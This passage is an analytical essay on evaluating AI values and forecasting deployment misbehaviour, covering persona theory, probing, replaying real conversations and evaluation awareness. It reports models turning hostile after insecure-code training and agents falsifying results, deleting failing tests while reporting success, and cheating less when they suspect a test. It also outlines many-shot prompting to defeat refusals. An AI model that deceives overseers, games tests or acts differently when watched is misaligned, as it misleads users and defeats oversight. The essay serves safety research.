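A model that answers on behalf of whoever the prompt describes is doing what pre-training taught it. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) builds a theory of AI assistants on this point. During pre-training, a model learns to predict how documents continue. To predict the next line of a story or a speech by Barack Obama, it has to model the beliefs and intentions of the people involved, so it learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then favours one of them, the Assistant, who answers the user.

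The formal version of the persona selection model treats post-training as the updating of probabilities on evidence. Let k be a possible character for the Assistant, and let each training example consist of an input x and a response y. Then

P(k | examples) ∝ P(k) × P(y₁ | x₁, k) × P(y₂ | x₂, k) × …

A character becomes more probable if it would have been likely to give the trained responses.

For example, suppose that after pre-training the Assistant has a 90% chance of being a careful engineer and a 10% chance of being a saboteur. When asked for ordinary code, the engineer writes something insecure 5% of the time and the saboteur 80%. A developer then trains the model on one insecure program. The engineer's weight is now 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 and the saboteur's is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of the saboteur rises to 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%. A second such program raises it to 97%. The saboteur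 also gives bad advice about medicine and money, so training on code alone has also changed how the model behaves in those areas.

Marks and colleagues describe a real case like this, an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which training on insecure code led a model to express a desire to harm people or take over the world. The effect disappeared when the user explicitly asked for insecure code in each training example. The calculation gives the same result, because if both characters comply with such a request 90% of the time, the example leaves their probabilities unchanged at 90% and 10%.

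The theory also explains how context can make other characters more likely. Suppose training has reduced the probability of a character who complies with harmful requests to 1%. That character complies 90% of the time, and the usual Assistant complies 10% of the time. Each example in the prompt of the Assistant complying multiplies the odds of the compliant character by 9, so three examples multiply them by 729, from 1:99 to about 7:1, or a probability of 88%. Attackers do use long prompts filled with such examples to get past a model's refusals.

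There is some evidence for these characters inside models. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of models playing many kinds of character. They found a direction in this activity that reflects how far a model is acting as its usual Assistant. Pushing the activity towards the Assistant's end made a model more helpful and harmless, and pushing it away made the model more likely to identify as something else. They also report that a model's position along this direction predicts when it will slip into harmful or bizarre behaviour unlike its usual character. Marks and colleagues add that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters, and that emotional conversations can move a model away from the Assistant's end.

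This is a better argument than the survey profiles for locating values in the model. If a model trained to write insecure code also becomes hostile in unrelated conversations, its weights contain something general that connects the two behaviors, and an arbitrary if-then profile would lack that connection.

### Are a model's values a distribution over characters?

A model's values could be described as a list of characters, each with its own values and a probability, such as 97% honest engineer and 3% saboteur. Such a list supports predictions that an average does not. Suppose the engineer never falsifies a report and the saboteur always does. This model falsifies 3% of all reports, as does a model with a single character who falsifies each report with a probability of 3%. In conversations with ten reports each, however, the first model falsifies at least one report in 3% of conversations,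 and the second does so in 26% (1 − 0.97¹⁰). When the first model falsifies any reports, it falsifies all ten, which the second would almost never do.

An evaluator could look for this clustering, but a model might also repeat a falsification only because the first one is still in its context. Similarly, most of Vaid's agents repeated a cheat that was presented as their own. Clustering is therefore better evidence of a character when the later misconduct is very different from the earlier, as when a model that writes insecure code is also hostile in conversation.

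The probabilities also change with the context, so a single list cannot describe the model. A fuller description is

P(y | x) = Σ P(k | x) × P(y | x, k)

where x is now the whole context, y is what the model does, and the sum runs over the characters. The weights determine both factors, the character that each context brings out and what that character does. Like the function μ in *The Deterministic Horizon*, which assigns probabilities over rankings to each prompt, this is an if-then profile. It makes firmer predictions to the extent that the characters are few and coherent. With enough characters, one for each way of behaving, it would fit anything.

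A model may deceive users even when every character it plays is honest. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Its developer trains it to answer questions well but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to play an Alice who lies, or it could learn to play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, neither character lies, because Bob doesn't know the answer and Alice never speaks about the subject, but the user is still misled. Someone who examined only the characters' values would miss the deception, because it comes from the rule for switching between them.

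Marks and colleagues leave open how much of a model's behaviour its characters explain. On one view they discuss, the model is a neutral simulator and only the characters have goals. On another, the model has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant to serve them. They point out that outside the usual conversation format, post-trained models mostly behave like pre-trained ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, without that format, it continued with what looked like the end of a data file. This is evidence against a hidden agent that is always active, but not against goals that appear only in certain settings.

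Another of their experiments suggests that the Assistant's preferences also affect what the model writes for other speakers. The experiment used a text in which a user promises to toss a coin and assign one of two tasks, a dice calculation if it lands heads and a plan to harm a city's population if it lands tails. The text breaks off before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The pattern held across 50 versions, half of which assigned the harmless task to tails. The model from which Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 gave the two sides about equal probability. The Assistant was not choosing a task, since the user was the one speaking.

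The result shows that post-training changed more than what the Assistant says. One explanation is that the weights contain a preference that affects every kind of text. A simpler one is that few conversations in post-training go on to a harmful task, so the model learned that such texts usually continue harmlessly. An experiment could distinguish the two by having the coin decide between two harmless tasks that the Assistant likes to different degrees. The coin should still be biased if the weights contain a preference, but not if the model only learned that harm is rare.

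The theory's main weakness is that it can explain almost any failure. When Claude Haiku 4.5 called a correct sum incorrect and then corrected itself, Marks and colleagues suggested that the model was trying to play a character with conflicting traits and doing it badly. That may be right, but if researchers can always attribute odd behaviour to bad acting, no behaviour can be evidence against the theory. It would be easier to test if researchers used it to predict, before training a model, which unrelated behaviours the training would change.

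### Behaviour that training ties to a setting

Training can also make a model behave well in one setting and badly in another. Marks and colleagues' post on the persona selection model describes how Hua and colleagues trained the model Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints to its Python code only during evaluations. Type hints are notes that specify what kind of data a variable holds. After this training, the model added them when it could tell it was being evaluated.

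In the other case, Betley and colleagues trained a model to respond like the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When they told it the year was 1984, the setting of the first film, it behaved like that film's evil Terminator. The training had strengthened a link between the character and the films, and the date was enough to bring out the evil version.

In both cases the weights contain the whole pattern, including the condition that triggers it. A model without this training would not react to the date in the same way. An experiment that varied the prompt and kept the model fixed would not show this, because the prompt would account for all the difference in behaviour. A large effect of the environment is therefore compatible with the view that training put the behaviour in the weights.

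The reverse mistake is to infer from a model's good behavior in one setting that its weights contain nothing worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give an example of a misaligned model that human feedback had improved in chat. Someone who tested it only in chat would have thought the training had worked, but the change to the weights had affected the model's behavior only in that kind of setting.

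Developers have started to treat such cases separately. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed in the company's models. For misalignment that depends on context, it argues only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. This difference is reasonable because a pervasive fault would show up in almost any test, while a model that misbehaves only when told that it is 1984 would pass every test that leaves out the date.

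Someone with the relevant value would not recognise the date or the evaluation as a reason for the behaviour. A person who thought type hints made code clearer would want them most in code that other people would use. So although these patterns are stable and stored in the weights, they are poor candidates for values. They are better described as habits with a trigger or, in the Terminator's case, as two characters and a cue for switching between them.

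### Information that doesn't guide action

If weights can store values, researchers might look for them inside the model. They would need to show that the model uses the information it holds about what is good or bad, because it may not. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this gap between holding information and using it. The paper covers "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, which is the reward an action can be expected to bring. It does not cover moral values, but the same gap could exist for those.

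They tested three models, Qwen 2.5 7B, Qwen 2.5 32B and GPT-OSS-20B, in two environments. In one, the agent had 24 steps to reach a goal on a grid of 25 squares, some blocked, and could see only the neighbouring squares. In the other, it had to find and buy a product in a simulated online shop. The agents often repeated the same actions. Qwen 2.5 7B reached the goal on only 13% of the grids and repeated a pair of moves on 81%.

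Luo and colleagues asked whether the agents had failed to work out which action was better or had worked it out and then ignored it. They used a probe, a simple formula that takes a model's internal activity and predicts something from it:

1. Rate the available actions. On the grid, a move is better if it leaves a shorter route to the goal, as far as the agent could know from the squares it has seen. In the shop, Luo and colleagues let the model continue 40 times after each click on a product and averaged the results.
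2. Fit the probe on some of the situations, so that it picks out the better action from the model's internal activity.
3. Compare the probe's choice with the agent's in other situations.

In 34% to 58% of situations on the grid, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the agent chose a worse one. The opposite happened in less than 2%. When an agent chose badly, the probe was right at least 95% of the time on the grid and 79% to 89% in the shop.

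The model's activity might contain only a map, from which the probe itself learned to calculate the best move. Luo and colleagues partly answer this objection by comparing the probe with a rule that ignores obstacles and picks the move with the shortest direct distance. The probe still did well where a known obstacle required a detour and the rule failed. This shows that the activity contains more than the direct distance, but not that the model itself ranks the moves.

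Changing the activity is a better test of whether the model uses it. When Luo and colleagues pushed the activity in the direction the probe had picked out, the agents' choices changed little and inconsistently. Pushing it in the direction in which activity naturally differs between better and worse options influenced choices more reliably, especially in the later layers. In the shop, combining this method with the probe raised the larger Qwen model's average reward from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1. So the direction that is easiest to read information from may not be the one that affects what the agent does.

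The coding agent that edits a failing test could have the same gap. A probe might show that the model distinguishes honest reports from false ones perfectly, even as the agent writes a false one. The weights would then contain knowledge about honesty without making the agent give it any priority. To show that a model has the value in the stronger sense, researchers would need evidence that changing the internal signal changes what the agent reports in many settings.

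Zhang and colleagues took this step for personality traits in *From Representations to Behaviors*. They found internal features that respond to a trait in many situations, but features with similar patterns of activity could have quite different effects when strengthened. They therefore kept only features that also shifted the model's responses in the expected direction, although a shift on one question was enough. The evidence was weaker for some traits than for others. The feature for openness was active for 234 of 500 descriptions of open behaviour and 102 of 500 descriptions of the opposite. This gap was much smaller than the one for conscientiousness, and it narrowed when the researchers reworded the descriptions.

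### Traits that vary with the topic

Wei and colleagues found that the artificial neurons involved in a trait varied with the topic of the question, which seems to favour a more situational picture. They sorted questions into 30 topics and counted a neuron as relevant to a trait on a topic if instructions to play opposite personalities changed how often it was active by more than 10 percentage points. The trait could still be stored in the weights, which would then contain something like "outgoing when talking about travel" as well as a general tendency to be outgoing.

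A second experiment gives some idea of how much the topic matters. Wei and colleagues tried to make a model express a given personality by adjusting its neurons. Their method finds topics similar to the new question and adjusts the neurons that mattered for those topics. They compared it with an earlier method that adjusts a trait's neurons regardless of topic. GPT-4o scored how strongly the answers expressed the trait, out of 10.

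On an existing benchmark, the topic-based method averaged 9.59 and the earlier method 9.43. The whole advantage came from openness, where the score rose from 8.50 to 9.63. For agreeableness and conscientiousness, ignoring the topic worked slightly better. On a new benchmark, which Wei and colleagues designed to cover all 30 topics, the topic-based method scored higher on all five traits, but by an average of less than 0.2 points.

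Most of the effect therefore didn't require matching neurons to the topic, which suggests that these traits have a large component common to many situations. But the scores were so close to the maximum that the topic had little room to make a difference. The topic might matter more for a weaker adjustment, or for a model that nobody had pushed towards one end of a trait.

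## How far evaluation findings carry over to deployment

An evaluator could know a model's whole if-then profile and still not know how often the model will misbehave in use, since that also depends on which situations its users put it in. In practice, evaluators know only part of the profile. They test a model in some situations before its release and draw conclusions about millions of conversations that nobody has had yet. A test result can carry over to use in three strengths:

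- Ranking: the models that misbehave most in the test also misbehave most in use.
- Direction: if a behaviour is more common in a new model than in its predecessor during testing, it is also more common after release.
- Rate: the behaviour is as frequent in use as in the test.

If a test measures every model's rate correctly, it also ranks the models correctly and shows correctly whether a model's rate is higher or lower than its predecessor's. But the ranking can be correct even when the rates are far off, for example if the test exaggerates every rate tenfold. The direction of change between a model and its successor can be harder to get right than a ranking of many models, because the two models' rates are often close. A nearly perfect ranking of ten models may still put two neighbours in the wrong order. A ranking can also be wrong when the environment affects models in opposite ways,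 as Codex did in Dong and colleagues' experiments.

### A formula for the deployment rate

Divide the situations that a model meets in use into kinds. Let q(s) be the share of situations that are of kind s, and f(s) the probability that the model fails in one of them. The deployment rate is then

rate = Σ q(s) × f(s)

where the sum runs over all kinds of situation. The function f is an if-then profile with numbers in it, and q describes part of the environment.

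The following invented figures are for a coding agent that sometimes falsifies its results. The test suite consists mostly of faulty unit tests, because it would take thousands of runs on ordinary jobs to reveal a few failures.

| | Share of the test suite | Share of jobs in use | Old model falsifies | New model falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound test | 20% | 99.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Faulty test | 80% | 0.5% | 50% | 20% |

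In the suite, the old model falsifies 40% of its results and the new one 16%. In use, where 0.5% of jobs have a faulty test, the old model's rate is 0.995 × 0.1% + 0.005 × 50%, or about 0.35%, and the new model's is about 0.40%. The suite therefore overstates both rates and ranks the models in the wrong order, even though every failure rate in the table is exactly right. If 2% of real jobs had a faulty test, the rates in use would be 1.1% for the old model and 0.7% for the new one, and the suite's ranking would be correct. The evaluator therefore needs to know q as well as f.

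Anyone who calculates a deployment rate from test results assumes that the tests covered every relevant situation. Tests of single agents, for example, would have missed most of the cheating in Vaid's teams. Suppose the tested situations contribute 0.4 percentage points to the rate, and untested ones make up 1% of jobs. The real rate could then be between 0.4% and 1.4%, depending on how the system behaves in the untested ones.

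The other assumption is that the failure rate within each kind of situation is the same in deployment as in the evaluation. This is false if the two differ in a way that affects the model's behavior, such as whether the test files are locked. An evaluator can divide the situations more finely, for example by treating a faulty test with locked files as a separate kind. That makes this assumption safer, but it also leaves more kinds untested, which makes the first assumption riskier.

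### Replaying real conversations

Researchers at OpenAI found a way to avoid listing the situations. In deployment simulation, the method that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe, a new model continues conversations that people had with an older one:

1. Draw messages at random from users' recent conversations with the older model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
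2. Have the new model write the next reply, using software as close as possible to the real product's.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Fix a set of instructions for an AI grader for each kind of misbehaviour, and count how often it occurs. This share is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

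The sample comes from real traffic, so each kind of situation appears in it about as often as it did in use. The method takes q from that past traffic and measures f on the new model.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They removed identifying information first and left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and Codex. The graders looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

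The simulation was compared with OpenAI's existing adversarial suite, which consists of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine kinds of forbidden content across three model changes. In 13 of the 27 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases (92%), and the adversarial prompts did so in seven (54%).

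Part of this gap arises because none of the four models failed on any of the adversarial prompts about extremism, so those prompts predicted no change and missed three large changes. In the other ten cases with large changes, the simulation was right nine times and the adversarial prompts seven. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the adversarial prompts nine, so neither method did much better than a coin toss. The simulation's advantage is that it can detect a large change in a behaviour without anyone writing prompts for it.

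OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its forecasts of how often behaviours would occur had a median error of a factor of 1.5, which means forecasting 15 or about 7 cases per 100,000 when the true rate is 10. Across 60 pairs of behaviour and model, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, which compares rates by their ratios.

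A high correlation like this one is easy to get, because some misbehaviours are hundreds of times as common as others in every model. A forecaster who knows only that models invent facts far more often than they praise extremists will do well. For GPT-5.4, the published forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with the real rates on this scale. Using GPT-5.2's real rates as the forecast, instead of the simulation, gives about 0.87.

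Williams and colleagues formally tested their prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than assuming that nothing changes from one model to the next. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not significantly more accurate on average (p = 0.66). Among the 11 behaviours whose real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was more accurate for eight. Assuming no change works well when models change little, but it cannot warn a developer of large changes.

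The results for dishonest behaviour show how uneven the forecasts were.

| Cases per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would misstate its tools' results about three times as often as GPT-5.2. It was wrong about fabricated facts. It also predicted that calculator hacking, in which the model does arithmetic with its web browser while behaving as though it had searched for something, would almost disappear. Calculator hacking instead more than tripled, so the prediction was 21 times too low.

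The timing of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the results. After seeing the results, the team also corrected two errors that had favoured the simulation. In the final analysis, the simulation's rates were more accurate than those inferred from the adversarial prompts (p = 0.047), but the difference was not statistically significant for the forecasts registered before the release (p = 0.13).

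### Conversation starts and the test environment

A replay can go wrong because people start different conversations with the new model than they did with the old one, or because the software in the replay differs from the real product's. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by also having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, which they could do once it was in use. The error in the original forecast is then a product of two ratios:

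forecast ÷ real rate = (replay of GPT-5.2's conversations ÷ replay of GPT-5.4's conversations) × (replay of GPT-5.4's conversations ÷ real rate)

GPT-5.4 writes the replies in every term. The first ratio compares two sets of conversation starts in the same software, so it measures the error due to the starts. The second compares the replay software with the real product on conversations of the same kind, so it measures the error due to the test environment. If the older conversations double the rate and the replay software halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is correct despite both.

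The test environment caused most of the largest errors. If it had matched the real product perfectly, no forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the conversation starts can explain a factor of at most about 2.5, and the environment must explain a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies with different software from what ChatGPT's users get, a difference they have since removed. Tools are a more lasting problem, because a web search or a file may return something different by the time of the replay. Forecasts of tool misuse are especially vulnerable to this.

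This comparison also bears on whether a behaviour is a property of the weights. GPT-5.4 had the same weights in the replay and in the product, and the conversations began in the same way, yet calculator hacking was at least eight times as common in the product. Nobody had tried to change the model's behaviour between the two settings. An evaluator who had seen only the replay would have concluded that the model had nearly stopped this form of dishonesty.

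Misbehaviour rates also changed during a model's deployment. The rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although for the behaviours that varied most, the change of model made a larger difference. Users' habits may explain some of the weekly variation, and OpenAI also updated the system prompt during these periods, but the weights stayed the same. A single deployment rate is therefore an average over a changing environment, and Williams and colleagues concluded that they should probably have replayed only the most recent conversations.

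Agents are harder to replay than chats, because one job may involve hundreds of tool calls, and an unreleased model can't safely act on live systems. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools. They gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool results and read-only access to network services. A third model then compared a real and an imitated ending of each session and tried to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the imitator didn't have the extra help, the third model chose the imitation only 11.6% of the time.

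An imitation that fools one judge may still differ from the real thing in ways that affect the agent. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding sessions, it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions, which is more reassuring than fooling a judge.

Replays also miss rare failures. OpenAI puts the limit of detection at about one case in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. A new product feature can also create situations that no past conversation contains.

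### Public conversations and synthetic audits

Only a model's developer has its users' conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests how well an outsider could predict misbehaviour in deployment by using WildChat instead. WildChat is a public collection of a million conversations from people who used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 for free in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to share what they wrote. Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, and Sheahan and Carroll compared the rates of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in real traffic.

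The forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by a factor of about three on average, which is fairly good for conversations that are two to three years old and often only one or two messages long. The replay even produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although the people in WildChat had never used a model that did this. In their own comparison, Williams and colleagues found average errors of 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private conversations.

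Rankings carried over only moderately. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the models on each behaviour separately, the WildChat order and the real order had an average correlation of 0.57. In Williams and colleagues' version, using WildChat to pick the better of two models gave the right answer 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An outsider could use WildChat to tell common failures from rare ones, but should be careful about saying which of two similar models fails more often.

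The forecasts were worst for the six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents: lying about tools, calculator hacking, fabricating facts, concealing uncertainty, misrepresenting completed work, and promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the rest. This figure may compare the differences between forecast and actual rates, which would be larger here partly because several of these behaviours are common. It can't compare average factors of error, because the eight misbehaviours that include these six had an average error of only 3.6-fold. A second measure, which allows for sampling noise, also showed significantly larger errors for the six.

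All six are forms of dishonesty, so old conversations without tools help least with forecasting whether a model will deceive its users. Outsiders also rarely see a model's full reasoning, which can reveal whether it believed what it told the user. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. A grader who sees only a confident reply can't easily tell whether the model had doubts.

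Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. GPT-5.4 judged whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates long artificial conversations to test for high-stakes misconduct such as deceiving users or undermining oversight. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

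That agreement is surprising, since one method uses everyday requests and the other uses invented scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency towards safe behaviour that also applies when the stakes are high. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as inventing facts or complying too readily, in which case both methods measure general quality and provide little evidence about rare, serious misconduct.

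Only the first explanation would support the view that a model has broad values of its own, which show in very different settings. Researchers could test the two explanations by ranking the models again using only the serious misconduct that Petri finds. If the agreement with WildChat disappeared, the second explanation would be the better one. The models' ages may also contribute to the agreement, because newer models did better on both methods, and any two scores that improve over time will rank models similarly.

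The judge was an OpenAI model and may have favoured the OpenAI models in the comparison. Replacing it with a judge based on o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The figure of 0.973 measures how closely two tests agree, so it does not show that either ranking holds for how the 11 models behave in deployment.

### When the test is an environment of its own

Evaluation awareness is a model's suspicion, correct or not, that it is being tested. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, the test is a different environment from deployment, even when the task is copied exactly from real use. The failure rate measured in the test may therefore differ from the rate for the same task in deployment.

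Williams and colleagues measured awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They gave a separate copy of the model full transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or real use. They searched the original model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. They also searched for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model.

| | Ordinary test suites | Replayed conversations | Real traffic |
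|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 98.9% to 100% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2% to 26.8% (alignment suites only) | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.018% |
| Metagaming | 0.84% to 76% | Within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.12% |

The model recognised the suites mainly by their form, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". Some of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from users who were trying out its abilities or wanted help with schoolwork. The top row measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked, which models do much more often than they mention one unprompted. The close match between replays and real traffic was also found with GPT-5.2 replaying its own conversations, and a new model continuing an older model's conversations might notice that the earlier replies are not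 in its own style.

In some tests, newer models now very often consider whether they are being evaluated. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs in one pre-release test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model believed it was being evaluated, or whether considering the possibility affected what it did.

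Counting how often a model mentions being tested can also underestimate its evaluation awareness. Anthropic found significant evaluation awareness in Mythos 5, which the model didn't always put into words. For Mythos 5.2, the company therefore used tools that read a model's internal activity. These tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of the transcripts from the company's automated audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives neither the direction nor the size of the effect on behaviour, so a reader can't tell how to correct the company's results. Evaluators would like to find evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it believes it is being tested.

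A model that behaves differently when it suspects a test can cheat much more often in deployment than in evaluation. Suppose, for illustration, that it cheats in 5% of jobs when it suspects a test and in 30% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 95% of test runs, it will cheat in about 6% of them (0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%). If it suspects a test in only 5% of real jobs, it will cheat in about 29% of them, even though the weights and the task are the same.

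To estimate how a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behaviour, it is better to change only what the model believes. Comparing runs in which it did and didn't voice suspicion is unreliable, because more artificial runs arouse more suspicion and may also differ in how tempting or difficult they are. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on an online forum, describes a small experiment that used the better method. It ran a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating, with and without an opening line that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34% of runs to 7% for Claude Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for its predecessor, Fable 5.1.

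The effect of the test environment therefore depended on the model. Fable 5.2 cheated about 60% as often as Fable 5.1 without the line and less than one-seventh as often with it. Fable 5.2 cheated less in both cases, but an evaluator whose test looked like a test would have greatly overestimated the improvement. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single task and calls the results tentative. peralice also observed that Fable 5.2 cheated much less than Opus 5.5 in a set of honeypots but seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much elsewhere, which is consistent with these results.

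Evaluation awareness doesn't always make a model look better than it is. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared agents' decisions in safety tests and in real use when the agents met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about. Telling an agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but naming the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted its results substantially, in opposite directions.

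This may explain why a single line had such an effect on Fable 5.2. It stated that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about what the evaluator wanted to see. On this account, the model's guess about the test's purpose matters most. A model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence may continue despite a warning it would have heeded in real use, so the test makes it look less safe than it is.

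Models can also mistake reality for a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe a model that mistook real people for part of a simulation. They advise evaluators to treat misconduct as evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

### From rates to values

Measuring a rate directly in deployment avoids the problem of transfer, but it provides little information about a model's priorities. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents for the research organisation Transluce. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent assigned to convert a set of tests deleted one it had failed to convert, then reported the conversion as complete, much like the agent in the tests-must-pass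 product.

Agents that give false reports in 2% of sessions can have very different dispositions. If they have something to hide in only 4% of sessions, they misrepresent it half the time, but if they have something to hide in 40% of sessions, they misrepresent it one time in 20. The 2% rate is enough for a customer who wants to know how often to expect a false report, but it doesn't show how much weight the agents give to honesty.

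Conversely, a test suite full of temptations can reveal a weak regard for honesty that real users would seldom notice. The old model in the invented table falsifies half its results when a test is faulty, yet nearly all its users get true reports. It would be misleading to tell those users that the agent falsifies 40% of its work, but their experience doesn't show that the model is honest.

What evaluators can claim about deployment depends on how much of a finding carries over. If only the ranking carries over, they can say that one model is more honest than another, but not that either is honest enough for a particular job. If only the direction of a change carries over, they can say that a specific behaviour has become more or less common. They should name the behaviour, because one kind of dishonesty can increase while another stays about the same. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times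 as often as GPT-5.2 but misrepresented completed work about equally often.

Even an accurate forecast of the rate describes the model together with its users and software. To attribute honesty to the weights, an evaluator would have to show that f stays low in situations that rarely occur in current traffic, whether or not the model suspects a test. Replayed ordinary conversations seldom include such situations, and a suite that the model nearly always recognises as a test measures only how it behaves when it suspects one.

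## How to choose the environments for an evaluation

An evaluator can test a model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet in use, so the meaning of the results depends on how the evaluator chose those situations. Psychologists have the same problem with laboratory experiments. In the 1940s Egon Brunswik accused his fellow psychologists of a double standard because they sampled people carefully but gave them a few convenient tasks, then generalised to other situations without justifying it. He proposed representative design, which means sampling test situations from those to which the researcher wants to apply the conclusion.

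In a study published in 1944, Brunswik sampled situations from a student's daily life. For four weeks an experimenter followed her, stopped her at random moments, asked her to estimate the size of whatever object she was looking at, and then measured it. They did this in 180 situations, in the street, on campus and indoors. Hoffrage and Hertwig quote Brunswik's judgment that the sample might not perfectly represent life but was more varied than any laboratory design "could hope to be". Brunswik also conceded that he had never precisely defined the population of situations he was sampling.

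Even researchers who admire representative design seldom carry it out. *The Role of Representative Design in an Ecological Approach to Cognition* (Dhami, Hertwig and Hoffrage, 2004) reviewed 143 studies of how people such as doctors and managers weigh information when they make judgements. In 74 of these studies, the researchers placed themselves in Brunswik's tradition. Of those 74, 32 used real cases, but only 12 of the 32 drew the cases at random, and another 12 didn't report how they had chosen them. The other 42 used invented cases. Of these, 33 combined the features of a case in all sorts of ways, and only three reproduced the way the features go together in reality. Researchers outside the tradition did slightly better, with seven out of 56.

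One reason is the work involved, since researchers have to find out what the real situations are like before they can imitate them. Hogarth (2005), in *The challenge of representative design in psychology and economics*, calls Brunswik's demands a high methodological standard. Meeting that standard also may not always change the results. Dhami and colleagues found nine studies that compared judgements of representative and unrepresentative cases, and the results were mixed. In one, livestock experts seemed to use at least nine pieces of information when they rated pigs from written descriptions but fewer than three when they rated photographs. However, they saw only eight photographs, too few for a statistical analysis to detect many influences. In another, students weighed the features of cars differently in the two conditions, but the two sets of weights predicted their later choices equally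 well.

### Overconfidence and the choice of questions

Research on overconfidence provides the best-known evidence that the choice of situations can create an apparent trait. In a typical experiment, people answer two-choice general-knowledge questions and state how confident they are in each answer. Their confidence is usually higher than the share of questions they get right, and many psychologists took this as a stable flaw in human reasoning.

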